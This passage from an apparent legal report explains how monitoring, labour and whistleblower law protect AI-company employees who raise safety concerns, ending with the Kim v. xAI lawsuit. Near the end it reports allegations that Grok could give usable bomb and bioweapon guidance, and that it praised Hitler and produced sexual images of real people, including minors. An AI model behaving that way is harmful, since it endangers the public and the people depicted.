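Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 the same day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). After the bill's final passage, the law firm Barnes & Thornburg described it as barring surveillance tools that use AI to infer employees' emotions or to collect neural data. The ban might stop a company from scoring Slack messages for anger or discontent, but it would not stop the company from using a language model to work out who wrote an anonymous complaint, because that tool infers identity rather than emotion. Both laws should take effect on 1 January 2027.

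A third proposal, the "No Robo Bosses Act", dealt with what employers do with the results. It would have stopped companies from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people. Newsom vetoed it and called it overly broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Marr reported in *Punching In* (2026) that the state Senate had passed a revived version, SB 947, by June 2026.

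### Europe

European law requires employers to justify monitoring, even when staff know about it. The leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A Romanian company had asked a sales engineer, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers' enquiries. It banned personal use of its computers and recorded his messages for about a week. It found intimate exchanges with his fiancée and messages to his brother, and dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights held, by eleven votes to six, that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to private life. He knew about the ban, but the company had apparently not told him in advance that it might read the contents of his messages.

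The judges gave national courts a list of matters to examine:

1. whether the employer gave clear notice before monitoring began;
2. how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results;
3. whether it had legitimate reasons, which must be stronger if it reads contents rather than only tracking the flow of messages;
4. whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
5. what happened to the employee as a result;
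6. whether there were adequate safeguards, particularly against reading contents without prior notice.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds duties that apply before anyone complains. An employer needs a lawful basis for monitoring, must collect no more data than its purpose requires, and must assess the risks in advance if the monitoring is likely to endanger people's rights. Consent seldom provides the lawful basis, because regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The employer usually has to show that its legitimate interests outweigh the employees' interests. An American company's signed policy would therefore give employees in Europe notice of monitoring but would rarely be enough to make it lawful. The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU and is still bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

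Some European employees also have a say in which tools their employer may use. In Germany, employees can elect a works council to represent them at their workplace, and the employer needs its agreement before introducing technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance. The rule covers Slack because it keeps logs. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can bargain over who may search messages, for what reasons and with whose approval, but many workplaces don't have one.

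German courts have also refused to consider evidence from excessive monitoring. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court heard the case of a web developer whose employer had used software to record his keystrokes and take regular screenshots, then dismissed him for doing private work. The court excluded the recordings because the employer had no concrete suspicion of a crime or serious breach when it began monitoring him, and it ruled the dismissal invalid.

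### Searching every direct message for a complainant

Suppose an AI company receives an anonymous complaint through its hotline that staff rushed a biological-weapons evaluation. To find the author, the security team searches every employee's direct messages for similar wording.

If everyone works in California and has signed a clear policy, the search is probably lawful under the wiretap, stored-communications and privacy rules, because the messages have already arrived, the provider allows the export, and the policy has removed most of the expectation of privacy. The best privacy objection is that reading thousands of people's conversations to identify one complainant is disproportionate under the Consumer Privacy Act, but a public enforcer would have to bring that claim. Labour law may also restrict spying on employees who are acting together. The company takes a much greater legal risk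 if it finds the complainant and punishes her. A record of the search could help her show that the company searched for her and knew who she was.

In Europe the search itself would probably be unlawful. The company could investigate whether the evaluation was rushed without knowing who complained, so it would struggle to show that it needed to read anyone's private messages, let alone everyone's. The likely consequences for the person who complained, and any duty to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, would also count against the company. It would have a better case if it had evidence that someone had copied a model's weights, had already told staff that it might search their messages, and searched only those of the few people who had opened the files.

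Many AI companies have staff in the United States and Europe who share one Slack workspace. A search of "all direct messages" ordered in San Francisco would include those of an engineer in Dublin. Even if the company's policy satisfied a Californian court, the GDPR would still apply, so the company would have to exclude the engineer's messages or justify reading them under the European standard.

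## Do employees have a right to discuss safety with each other on company systems?

Most American employees have a legal right to discuss their working conditions with each other, but no general right to use the company's email or Slack to do it. Whether the right covers an AI safety concern depends on how closely the concern is tied to the employees' own jobs. The rules come from the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 and the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces it.

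Section 7 of the Act protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. An employer that fires or threatens them for it breaks the law, which makes the section an important exception to at-will employment. The action must be concerted, meaning that employees act together or one acts on behalf of others. An engineer who asks in the launch channel why an evaluation didn't run may be speaking only for herself. If she writes that four people on her team have to sign off on tests they had no time to finish, she is bringing a group complaint. The Act also covers her if she is trying to start a group complaint, for example by asking whether colleagues want to write to management together.

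In *Miller Plastic Products* (2023), the Board took a broad view of what counts as concerted activity. Crystal Carey, the Board's general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute, wants the Board to reverse this decision and others, according to Mondaq's *Relief May Soon Be On The Way For Employers Before The NLRB*.

### Supervisors and managers

The Act does not cover supervisors, whom it defines by authority rather than job title as people who use independent judgement to hire, fire, discipline or assign work to other employees, to direct them responsibly, or to recommend such decisions effectively. The Supreme Court has also excluded managerial employees, who help to make company policy or have real discretion in carrying it out. Professionals who are neither supervisors nor managerial employees keep their rights, however well paid they are.

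A research lead who suggests experiments to three colleagues is probably an employee under the Act. A lead who assigns their work and is accountable for the results is probably a supervisor, and the company could usually dismiss him for joining a safety petition without breaching the Act. Someone who decides whether a model has passed its safety tests may be a managerial employee, and so also unprotected, even if nobody reports to her. The people who know most about a launch and have the most power to stop it are therefore the most likely to lack protection. If a team asks its lead to pass on a complaint, the Act may protect the team but not the lead.

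### From the lunch break to email

The law on company email grew out of *Republic Aviation Corp. v. NLRB* (1945), a case about an aircraft maker that fired a worker for recruiting for a union at the plant on his own time. The Supreme Court upheld the National Labor Relations Board's view that an employer may ban such activity during working time but generally not during breaks, even though it owns the building. Employees need some way to reach each other, and they are all together at the workplace.

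The Board treated equipment differently, holding over several decades that employees had no right to use the company's noticeboards, photocopiers, telephones or public-address system for Section 7 purposes. It extended this rule to email in *Register Guard* (2007), a case that arose after an Oregon newspaper disciplined a union president over three emails. The majority reasoned that *Republic Aviation* protected face-to-face conversation between employees but gave them no right to use the employer's devices.

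Seven years later, in *Purple Communications* (2014), a Board with different members decided that email was a "natural gathering place", more like the canteen than the photocopier. It ruled that employees who already had work email could use it for protected discussion in their own time, unless the employer showed special circumstances.

The NLRB's *Caesars Entertainment d/b/a Rio All-Suites Hotel and Casino* (2019) overruled that decision and still governs. The employer, a Las Vegas casino with about 3,000 staff, had a handbook that forbade them to send "non-business information" on its computers. The majority accepted that property rights must give way if employees would otherwise have no adequate way to communicate. But the casino's staff all worked on one site with a cafeteria and break rooms, and most American adults have a smartphone and a personal email account. Company email might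 be more convenient, but the majority held that the Act does not entitle employees to the most convenient means.

Lauren McFerran, the dissenting member, argued that employees are already on the email system lawfully, just as they are in the canteen, so it shouldn't matter whether they could talk somewhere else. The majority replied that, by her reasoning, staff could borrow an idle delivery truck to drop off union flyers. This objection applies less to a messaging system than to a truck, because one more message costs the company almost nothing and doesn't get in anyone's way.

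Under *Caesars*, an employer may ban non-business use of its systems as long as it does not discriminate against protected discussion and employees have another reasonable way to communicate. *Register Guard* defined discrimination narrowly, as treating messages of a similar kind differently because of their Section 7 content. An employer could therefore let staff sell concert tickets by email while banning appeals on behalf of any organisation, including unions. A company that hosts Slack channels on pets and national politics but closes one where staff compare their workloads would be open to a discrimination claim, though it would argue that the channels carry different kinds of message.

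### Remote staff and Slack

The Board expected few workplaces to qualify for the exception that applies when employees have no other reasonable way to communicate with each other. It reasoned that almost everyone still went to a workplace, citing a figure that 3.4% of the workforce worked from home at least half the time. The pandemic made that figure obsolete within months. Remote colleagues who have never met and know each other only by their Slack names have a much stronger claim to the exception than the casino's staff had. They may be unable to find out who works on another team without the company's directory.

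The majority also noted that unions had organised the crews of 58 ocean-going steamships, and travelling salesmen who met four times a year, without email. Yet it conceded that such groups might qualify for the exception. It left open whether the exception covers systems other than email, which matters at a company where hardly anyone sends email. According to the NLRB's *Board Restores Employers’ Right to Restrict Use of Email*, the exception concerns communication on breaks during the workday. If so, an employer could not defeat a remote employee's claim just by showing that colleagues could meet after work.

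Researchers who share a San Francisco office would probably not qualify, because they can talk at lunch and have their own phones. But their employer may weaken that argument if it also forbids them to discuss anything about work on apps such as Signal. *Caesars* lets a company restrict its own systems partly because staff can talk on personal devices, and such a ban removes that alternative. The employer would have a sound reason to ban discussion of model designs on personal phones, since Section 7 gives nobody a right to spread trade secrets, but not to ban complaints about working hours.

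*Caesars* has another odd consequence for safety concerns. It lets employers ban non-business messages, which wouldn't stop an engineer from asking on Slack whether an evaluation ran, because that is a business question. But the more her question is part of her job, the harder it is to describe as the mutual aid among employees that Section 7 protects. If she complains instead that management is overworking the testing team, her complaint falls much more clearly within Section 7, and the company has a better argument for keeping the discussion off Slack.

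### Rules that discourage discussion

The Board judges most other workplace rules by a stricter test, which it adopted in *Stericycle* (2023). Mondaq's *NLRB General Counsel Issues Memorandum Asking Board To Overturn Biden-Era Precedent* explains that the general counsel must prove that a rule has a reasonable tendency to discourage employees from exercising their rights. The Board reads the rule from the perspective of an employee who depends on the job and is considering protected activity. If the general counsel proves this, the rule is presumptively unlawful, but the employer can overcome the presumption by showing that the rule serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not serve. Under the previous test, from *Boeing* (2017), the Board weighed the rule's effect on employees against the employer's reasons, with no presumption either way.

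A rule such as "never discuss internal matters outside approved channels" would probably fail under *Stericycle*, because an anxious employee could take it to cover conversations about overtime or about whether managers punish people who complain. A rule would probably survive if it kept model weights, unreleased designs and customer data off personal apps and stated that staff may discuss pay and conditions anywhere.

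The choice of test can decide a case. In October 2026, the Board upheld a Tesla rule on the use of company technology at a New York plant where employees were organising, according to *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row* (Smith, 2026). In what appears to be the same case, National Law Review's *Top Five Labor Law Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that the policy restricted employees from forwarding work emails and documents to personal accounts. The general counsel argued for the stricter test because the policy controlled information as well as computers. The judge instead applied *Caesars*, finding that the restrictions could not be separated from the use of company technology, and the Board affirmed.

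The policy expressly preserved employees' right to share information about wages, benefits and working conditions, so the ruling does not authorize a general ban on talking about work. It also did not test the limits in *Caesars*, because the general counsel did not allege discrimination or a lack of other means of communicating. But the ruling weakens the position of an engineer who wants to email herself an evaluation report, because the company could defend its rule as a restriction on its equipment even if its main aim is to keep the report inside the company.

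### Spying on employees who organise

Employers may not spy on protected activity or give employees the impression that they are doing so. An employer creates that impression if an employee would reasonably conclude from its words or actions that it was watching her protected activity. Managers may observe what employees do openly in front of them, so a manager who belongs to the launch channel may read it. But he would likely create an unlawful impression of spying if he told an engineer he knew what her group had said about workloads in a private channel.

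This ban can make a search unlawful even if the privacy statutes permit it. A company that searched direct messages to find out who was organising a complaint about hours would probably violate the ban. The ban less clearly covers a search for the author of an anonymous report on a biological-weapons test, because one person's report about danger to the public may be neither concerted nor about working conditions.

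Jennifer Abruzzo, the general counsel under President Biden, tried to extend the ban to ordinary monitoring. In an October 2022 memo, she urged the Board to consider an employer's monitoring as a whole and presume it unlawful if it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. An employer with a strong enough business need could keep monitoring, but would normally have to tell staff what technology it used, why, and what it did with the results. Considering monitoring as a whole would have suited AI companies, where Slack exports, access logs and screen recording may each look harmless alone. But a general counsel's memo only guides the agency's own lawyers. The Board never adopted her test, and William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo in February 2025. The older bans remain in force because they rest on Board decisions.

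### The Board in 2026

For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to decide cases. It regained a quorum on 7 January 2026 (Faegre Drinker, *Sixth Circuit Rules against NLRB’s Cemex Decision, and Other Key Labor Developments*, 2026), and another member joined on 17 August (Brightmine, *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*). On 26 August, Carey asked the Board, which now had a Republican majority, to overturn *Stericycle* in a case against Honeywell. *Stericycle* was still in force when the Board decided the October technology case, though the Board's members said they were open to reconsidering the relevant precedents.

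The new majority has already made it easier to punish employees for how they behave during protected activity. In *Lion Elastomers*, decided on 23 September 2026, it confirmed that one general test applies, as Mondaq's *Workplace Civility* explains. The general counsel must show that the employee engaged in protected activity, and that the employer knew of it and was hostile to it. The employer can still win by proving that it acted because of misconduct. Suppose a company fires an engineer for calling her director a liar in a Slack thread about understaffed testing. Even if the thread is protected, the company can argue that it fired her for the insult, but it will struggle if other people have called each other liars on Slack and kept their jobs.

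The Board's one Democrat, David Prouty, dissented. According to National Law Review's *The First Domino Falls* (2026), the majority said it was only recognising the effect of an appeals court's 2024 ruling, and Prouty objected that this let one court undo years of the agency's work. More reversals are likely. The Supreme Court has left in place a ruling that the president may remove Board members without cause, so the law may change more often when the presidency changes hands.

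An employee cannot sue under Section 7 herself. She has six months to file a charge with the Board's staff, and the general counsel decides whether to pursue it. Under the agency's current procedure, she must supply initial evidence within two weeks of filing, which is a short time if she lost access to Slack the day she was let go.

### Is danger to the public "mutual aid or protection"?

Section 7 protects a concerted safety discussion only if it is for "mutual aid or protection". The Supreme Court read that phrase broadly in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978). Employees at a Texas paper-products plant wanted to hand out a newsletter that opposed putting a "right-to-work" law into the state constitution and criticised a presidential veto of a higher minimum wage. The Court held that employees may use politics and other outside channels to improve their lot as employees. It added that at some point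 the connection to their interests becomes too weak for Section 7 to protect the activity.

An earlier decision limits how employees may criticise what their employer sells. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), television technicians in a contract dispute handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning the dispute. The Court allowed the station to fire them for disloyalty. The Board has since protected public criticism that employees tie to a labour dispute, unless it is too disloyal or made with reckless or malicious disregard for the truth. Courts can take a harsher view of disloyalty than the Board. In *MikLin Enterprises v. NLRB* (2017), workers who wanted paid sick leave had put up posters suggesting that customers might be eating sandwiches made by sick staff. A federal appeals court let their employer, a Jimmy John's franchisee, fire them,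 even though the posters concerned their own conditions as well as customers' health.

Health-care cases are the nearest precedents for AI safety, because nurses often object to dangers that mainly affect other people. In *Misericordia Hospital Medical Center v. NLRB* (1980), a federal appeals court protected a nurse who had helped prepare a critical report for a hospital accreditation body. The report dealt with staffing, which affected the nurses' work as well as the patients' care. But in *Waters of Orchard Park* (2004), the Board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because it found that they had acted out of concern for the residents rather than about their own working conditions.

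These cases suggest how the Board might treat different complaints about the same launch. Section 7 protects engineers who write that they are testing a model on four hours' sleep, because they are complaining about working conditions. It probably also protects them if they write that they have two days for tests that need three weeks and that their names will be on the report, because that message concerns their workload and professional reputations as well as public danger. If they write only that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, they look more like the nurses who reported the heat, and probably have no protection.

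*Eastex* protects people pursuing their interests as employees, so engineers who fear a catastrophe would have difficulty arguing that they are protected because it would kill them too. They share that danger with everyone else. Safety researchers have a better argument, because their job is to make the model safe, and a dispute over whether management lets them do it properly is a dispute about their work. A sympathetic Board could accept that, but its past decisions generally leave complaints about the quality of a service unprotected unless employees connect them to their own working conditions. The Board does not appear to have decided a case about catastrophic AI risk.

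The less an employee's warning has to do with her own interests, the less Section 7 protects it. She has a stronger claim to protection if she honestly describes how the danger affects her team's work and raises it together with colleagues. Raising it inside the company first is probably safer too, since *Jefferson Standard* and *MikLin* both concerned public attacks on the employer.

### Google's 2019 dismissals

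The best-known test of these rules at a technology company began in November 2019, when Google fired Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman, who had all been involved in activism at the company. Google said it fired them for breaking its data-security rules by searching for and sharing internal material outside the scope of their jobs. The employees said that Google's culture encouraged staff to look at each other's documents, and that the company was punishing them for organising.

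In December Google fired a fifth employee, a security engineer named Kathryn Spiers. She had written a browser notification telling colleagues that they had a right to take part in protected concerted activity. It appeared when they visited the website of a consulting firm that Google had hired, which was known for advising employers about unions. Google said she had misused a security tool. Spiers replied that engineers often made unofficial changes like this, and that during the 2018 staff walkout someone had changed the default desktop wallpaper to show a penguin holding a protest sign. If she was right, Google would have had trouble defending the firing under *Caesars*, which the Board issued that same month, because a company may not start enforcing a neutral rule only when employees use its tools to organise.

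The Board's prosecutors at first treated the five differently depending on what they had protested about. In December 2020 they issued a complaint over the dismissals of Berland and Spiers, whose activities concerned the consultants and employees' own rights. It left out Duke, Rivers and Waldman, who had campaigned against Google working for US Customs and Border Protection. In 2021, after President Biden replaced the general counsel, Acting General Counsel Peter Sung Ohr decided that those three also had a case.

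The Board's members never ruled on the dismissals, so they did not settle whether employees are seeking mutual aid or protection when they object to what their company's technology does to other people. The official who decides what to prosecute changed between 2020 and 2021, although the facts did not. An employee at an AI company with a similar claim would also depend on the view of whoever holds that office.

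### The petition and staff groups of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. By 28 July 350 OpenAI employees, about 3% of its staff, had signed, according to a count quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The ordinary employees who signed were clearly acting together, and *Eastex* allows them to appeal to government. But they wrote about risks to society. Although they could argue that automating AI research would also automate their own jobs, they did not make that point in the statement, so a claim under Section 7 would probably fail.

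The signatories had little need for legal protection at the time, because their employers agreed with them. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement himself, and that OpenAI said it agreed AI development might need pacing. A company can't easily call staff disloyal for holding its own position. But if the company changed its position, an at-will employee who had signed would be named on a public list and have only a weak Section 7 claim to protect her.

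The Right to Warn signatories of 2024 would have had a better claim, at least those who were still employees and not supervisors, because their demands about confidentiality agreements and retaliation concerned their terms of employment. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the Board had already held that employers may not offer severance agreements with confidentiality or non-disparagement clauses that broadly waive employees' Section 7 rights. Carey has asked the Board to overturn that decision too.

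Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google discussed his posts in office messaging channels, in encrypted chats and at private dinners, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Some urged executives to pause development. One Anthropic employee wrote that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

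If employees had discussed human extinction over dinner instead of on Slack, the conversation would have stayed off the company's servers, but Section 7 still would not have covered it. Employees who discussed whether managers would punish them for agreeing with Coxon had a much stronger claim to protection in either place.

Employees can also win an argument on Slack without a legal right to have it there. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes internal messages from an episode that began on 1 June, when the company's chief strategy officer previewed a blog post on AI policy for employees. OpenAI's management could have lawfully ignored the messages, since a company's policy positions are less closely related to its employees' working conditions than its testing schedule is.

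After Coxon's resignation, former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which is trying to make this kind of pressure last. According to The Irish Times, it aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Its members' protection would depend largely on what they demand. If they ask for stronger safeguards on a model, they are challenging a product decision, and even a company with a recognised union would not normally have to bargain over that. They would be much better protected if they asked for enough time to finish evaluations, the right to refuse to sign a safety report they think is false, and protection from dismissal for saying so.

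## When does general US whistleblower law protect an internal safety report?

General whistleblower law protects an internal safety report mainly when the employee reasonably believes that her employer is breaking the law. Unlike Section 7, this protection does not depend on whether she acts with colleagues or in their interests, so an engineer who warns about biological weapons only to protect the public can qualify. Managers can qualify too. But the employee has to connect the danger to a law, and many of the dangers that worry AI safety researchers involve no illegal conduct.

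The statutes differ in detail, but an employee who claims retaliation generally has to prove four things:

1. she made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that meets the statute's conditions;
2. her employer knew, or in some states merely suspected, that she had made it;
3. the employer fired her or otherwise seriously harmed her position at work;
4. her report was at least part of the reason.

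### What each element requires

For most staff of frontier developers, the main statute is California Labor Code section 1102.5. According to the text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, it protects reports to a government agency, to anyone with authority over the employee, and to any colleague with authority to investigate, discover or correct the reported violation. It does not require a particular form, so a question that the engineer's manager reads in the launch channel could count, as could a hotline report. A direct message to a friend on another team probably would not.

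The engineer does not have to name the law she thinks the company is breaking. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), the state's standard jury instruction, adds that her motive is irrelevant and that her report can be protected even if the employer already knew what she told it or if reporting problems is part of her job. The rule about job duties particularly helps safety researchers, because having such duties weakens a claim under Section 7.

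An engineer who posted a report under her own name can easily prove that her employer knew she made it. If she reported anonymously, she has to show that the company identified her, and a log of who searched her messages could help. California law also protects her if the employer believes that she made a report or might make one. For example, if a company fires an engineer because it wrongly concluded from its access logs that she wrote to the attorney general, she can sue.

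Dismissal plainly satisfies the third element, but slights that would only anger or upset someone do not. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) quotes an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". For example, a manager who stops inviting a critic to launch meetings may harm the critic's career without doing anything a court would recognise as retaliation.

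California law has two further limits. An employee who reports an activity to her manager is protected even if she is reasonably mistaken about its being illegal, but one who refuses to take part is protected only if a court finds that the activity would actually have broken the law. An engineer who refuses to sign a misleading safety report therefore has to be right about the law. The section also covers only employees. *Courts Clarify California Whistleblower Law* (Borkenheim, 2025) reports that the state's Supreme Court, in a 2025 ruling on an elected city treasurer, remarked that the section does not protect independent contractors. That could exclude outside specialists whom a company hires to test its models.

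### How the company's stated reason becomes the dispute

California courts assess the fourth element, the causal link, in two stages, which Justice Kruger set out for the state's Supreme Court in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who sold paint for PPG, twice reported through its anonymous ethics hotline that his supervisor wanted him to mis-tint slow-selling paint so that PPG would not have to buy it back. PPG later fired him, citing poor performance.

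The employee must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. It need not have been the only or main reason. If she succeeds, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same for "legitimate, independent reasons" without the report, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. This standard is much harder to meet than the employee's because the evidence must make the claim highly probable.

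Suppose the engineer who asked about the skipped evaluation also emailed the test plan to her personal account, and the company fires her for mishandling confidential information. To show that her question contributed to the firing, she might point to the timing or to a message in which a director called her a troublemaker. The company must then prove that it is highly probable it would have fired her for the email alone. She wins if the jurors think this is only slightly more likely than not.

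Most of the argument will therefore be about the email, and it may hardly touch on whether the evaluation should have run. The company will point to its written rule, the training she took and other people it has fired for the same thing. She will look for colleagues who forwarded similar files and kept their jobs. She will also ask why anyone was checking her email, since a search that began the day after she complained suggests that the complaint led to her dismissal. The company holds nearly all of this evidence, so she may need a lawsuit to obtain it.

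An employee can prove that her report contributed to her punishment and still lose. A Los Angeles sheriff's deputy reported a confrontation with a retired colleague and was then suspended and had his home searched, among other things. According to Borkenheim, writing for the law firm Littler, a jury found that his whistleblowing contributed to the department's actions, but that the department would have taken them anyway. He received no damages, and in July 2025 an appeals court refused to make the county pay his legal fees. Borkenheim advises employers to document their reasons for such decisions. An employee who is about to raise a serious concern has equally good reason not to break even minor rules, because the company may later cite the violations to justify punishing her.

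### Which reports each law covers

Two federal statutes can also protect whistleblowers at AI companies, although Congress wrote them to address financial wrongdoing. New York has a broader state law.

| Law | Does an internal report count? | What must the report concern? | Which employers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) | Yes, if it goes to a supervisor or someone able to investigate | Mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), or other federal law on shareholder fraud | Mainly public companies and their consolidated subsidiaries |
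| Dodd-Frank Act (2010) | Not by itself; the employee must have gone to the SEC | Violations of securities law | Public and private |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes, if it goes to someone with authority | A breach of local, state or federal law | Public and private |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Yes, if it goes to a supervisor | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Public and private |

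Sarbanes-Oxley fits an ordinary workplace warning better than Dodd-Frank does, because an employee can qualify for protection by telling her boss. The harder requirement is what the report must be about. An engineer who tells her manager that a model could help someone make a weapon is not reporting fraud, but she may be if she reports that the company falsely told investors it had tested for that risk. Wire fraud can also include deceiving customers, so a report that the company sold a model by claiming safeguards it lacked might qualify, though courts have disagreed about whether the fraud must affect shareholders.

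To bring a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, an employee must first file a complaint with the Labor Department, normally within 180 days of the retaliation. The burden of proof is the same as in California. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that she doesn't have to prove her employer meant to retaliate. If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can usually take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury, according to *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)*, the department's copy of the statute. That option is valuable because investigations can be very slow. The department took nearly four years to investigate a complaint by John Barnett, a Boeing whistleblower who relied on a separate aviation law, as Wilson and colleagues describe.

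Dodd-Frank offers more money, including double back pay, but the Supreme Court limited who can claim it in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a property company, reported suspected securities violations to senior management and was fired before he had reported anything to the SEC. The Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC. Somers had also missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim, so he had no claim under either law.

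This ruling discourages employees from giving the company a chance to fix the problem first. An employee who tells only her manager and is fired the next day has no Dodd-Frank claim, even if she was right. She can report to her manager and a financial regulator on the same day, but few engineers who ask an ordinary question about a launch will think of contacting a regulator.

Employees gain whistleblower protection under Sarbanes-Oxley when their company lists on a stock market. Google DeepMind's staff already have it because their parent company, Alphabet, is public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, planned to go public on 12 June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. A listing extends the protection to xAI's staff if SpaceX includes xAI's finances in its consolidated accounts, as parent companies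 normally do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's staff would also gain it if their companies went public.

Listing also gives employees more company statements to check. A company selling shares to the public must describe its main risks, and an AI developer can hardly do that without discussing safety. An engineer who knows that one of those descriptions is false can seek protection under Sarbanes-Oxley much more directly than one who knows only that a model is dangerous. But the Act applies once a company has registered its shares or has to file public reports, so someone who objects to a draft prospectus months before the listing may not yet be protected.

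### Dangers that break no law

California jurors may be told that the law doesn't protect an employee for reporting policies she thinks are "merely unwise" or "wasteful". An employee who believes her company is taking a reckless but legal risk has the same problem, however serious the risk. If an AI model could help kill thousands of people but no law requires the company to test for that, section 1102.5 may not cover her warning. An employee who reports a small breach of a record-keeping rule has a much stronger claim.

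One way round the problem is to rely on the company's promises. If a developer publicly commits to an evaluation and skips it, an employee can argue that the company has deceived its customers or investors, which is illegal even if skipping the evaluation is not. Wilson and colleagues, whose organisations campaign for AI whistleblower protection, point out that this argument doesn't protect staff who report dangerous models at a company that has made no safety promises. The most cautious developers may also give their employees the most grounds for complaint, because they put more of their commitments in writing.

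New York's law covers specific dangers to public health or safety as well as legal violations. If an AI company's engineers in San Francisco and New York send their managers the same warning, the law may protect only the one in New York. She would still have to show that the danger is specific. A report that a named model gave usable instructions for growing a pathogen would support a claim far better than a prediction that superintelligence will end badly.

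Most other states offer less protection. Wilson and colleagues count 44 states with a public-policy exception to at-will employment, which lets an employee sue if her dismissal harms the public interest. But courts have required whistleblowers to identify a specific statute that the employer violated. Congress has passed whistleblower laws for workers in aviation, nuclear power, food safety and mining, which already have many safety rules that an employer could violate. It has not passed one for AI workers, although senators have proposed a bill. California's SB 53 now covers some catastrophic risks.

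Section 1102.5 also does not cover reports that only foreign law has been broken. An engineer in California who reports that her employer is misleading European regulators about a model's tests may be describing a clear violation of European law. For the section to protect her, she would need to identify a local, state or federal law that the same conduct breaks.

### Kim v. xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI will test how far existing law protects an employee who gives a safety warning. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in Santa Clara County on 9 June. In it, Kim alleges that he warned that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction.

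Kim alleges that he first complained in December 2024 that xAI was putting too little into safety, telling both his supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, and the company's safety adviser, Dan Hendrycks. In January 2025 he warned that Grok could give people usable guidance on bombs and biological weapons, and in July he proposed stronger tests and training the model to refuse dangerous questions. In August he sent the legal department a report on racial discrimination in the model, and Ba received a copy. On Friday 12 September he updated Elon Musk on the work. Ba fired him the following Monday, saying that the safety project was "not working out".

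If these allegations are true, three of the four elements look strong. Kim reported to people with authority, Ba knew he had, and Ba dismissed him. Kim also has evidence of a causal link, since he alleges that Hendrycks objected to the dismissal that night and that Ba kept changing his reasons for it. A jury may well infer from shifting explanations that the real reason was something else. The defence could respond that Hendrycks is not a neutral witness. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, which named Kim its president shortly before the suit, as Claims Journal reported.

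It is less certain that Kim's reports count as protected disclosures. He has to prove only that he had reasonable cause to believe his information disclosed a violation, not that xAI broke the law. His lawyers cite several laws, some of which fit the facts better than others.

The weapons claim relies partly on a federal ban on distributing information about making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. The ban applies only if the distributor knows that the recipient intends to commit a violent federal crime. xAI could surely foresee that some users would misuse Grok, but that is different from knowing what a particular user planned. Kim's discrimination claim cites a California statute on government use of AI, but the passage his lawyers quote says only what "should" happen, so xAI can argue that a private company cannot violate it.

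The consumer-protection claim looks stronger. Kim believed that xAI was telling customers that Grok was safe, unbiased and accurate when it was not. That belief concerned what the company was already doing rather than a prediction, and his August report offered evidence of bias. xAI may reply that he was complaining about the model rather than how the company advertised it. A California appeals court has held that an employee need not say expressly that the employer is breaking the law, which helps Kim, but he must still show that he reasonably believed at the time that xAI was breaking it.

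In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts, and after Kim left, users had it create sexual images of real people, including minors. These events might lead a jury to conclude that his fears were reasonable, but they don't necessarily show that the danger was illegal when he reported it.

If the court accepts that reporting a near-certain future violation is protected, many AI safety warnings would qualify, because a careless enough developer will eventually break some law. Employers would object that almost any complaint about a risky product could then count as whistleblowing. If the court rejects the theory, Kim could still win on the narrower claim about consumers, which would leave the wider question open.

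Kim also alleges that xAI fired him partly to stop his equity from vesting, and he seeks damages from SpaceX as well. No defence or ruling appears to have been publicly reported so far. Sarbanes-Oxley would probably not have helped him even if SpaceX had been public when he lost his job, because he sued 267 days later.

### What a contract may not forbid

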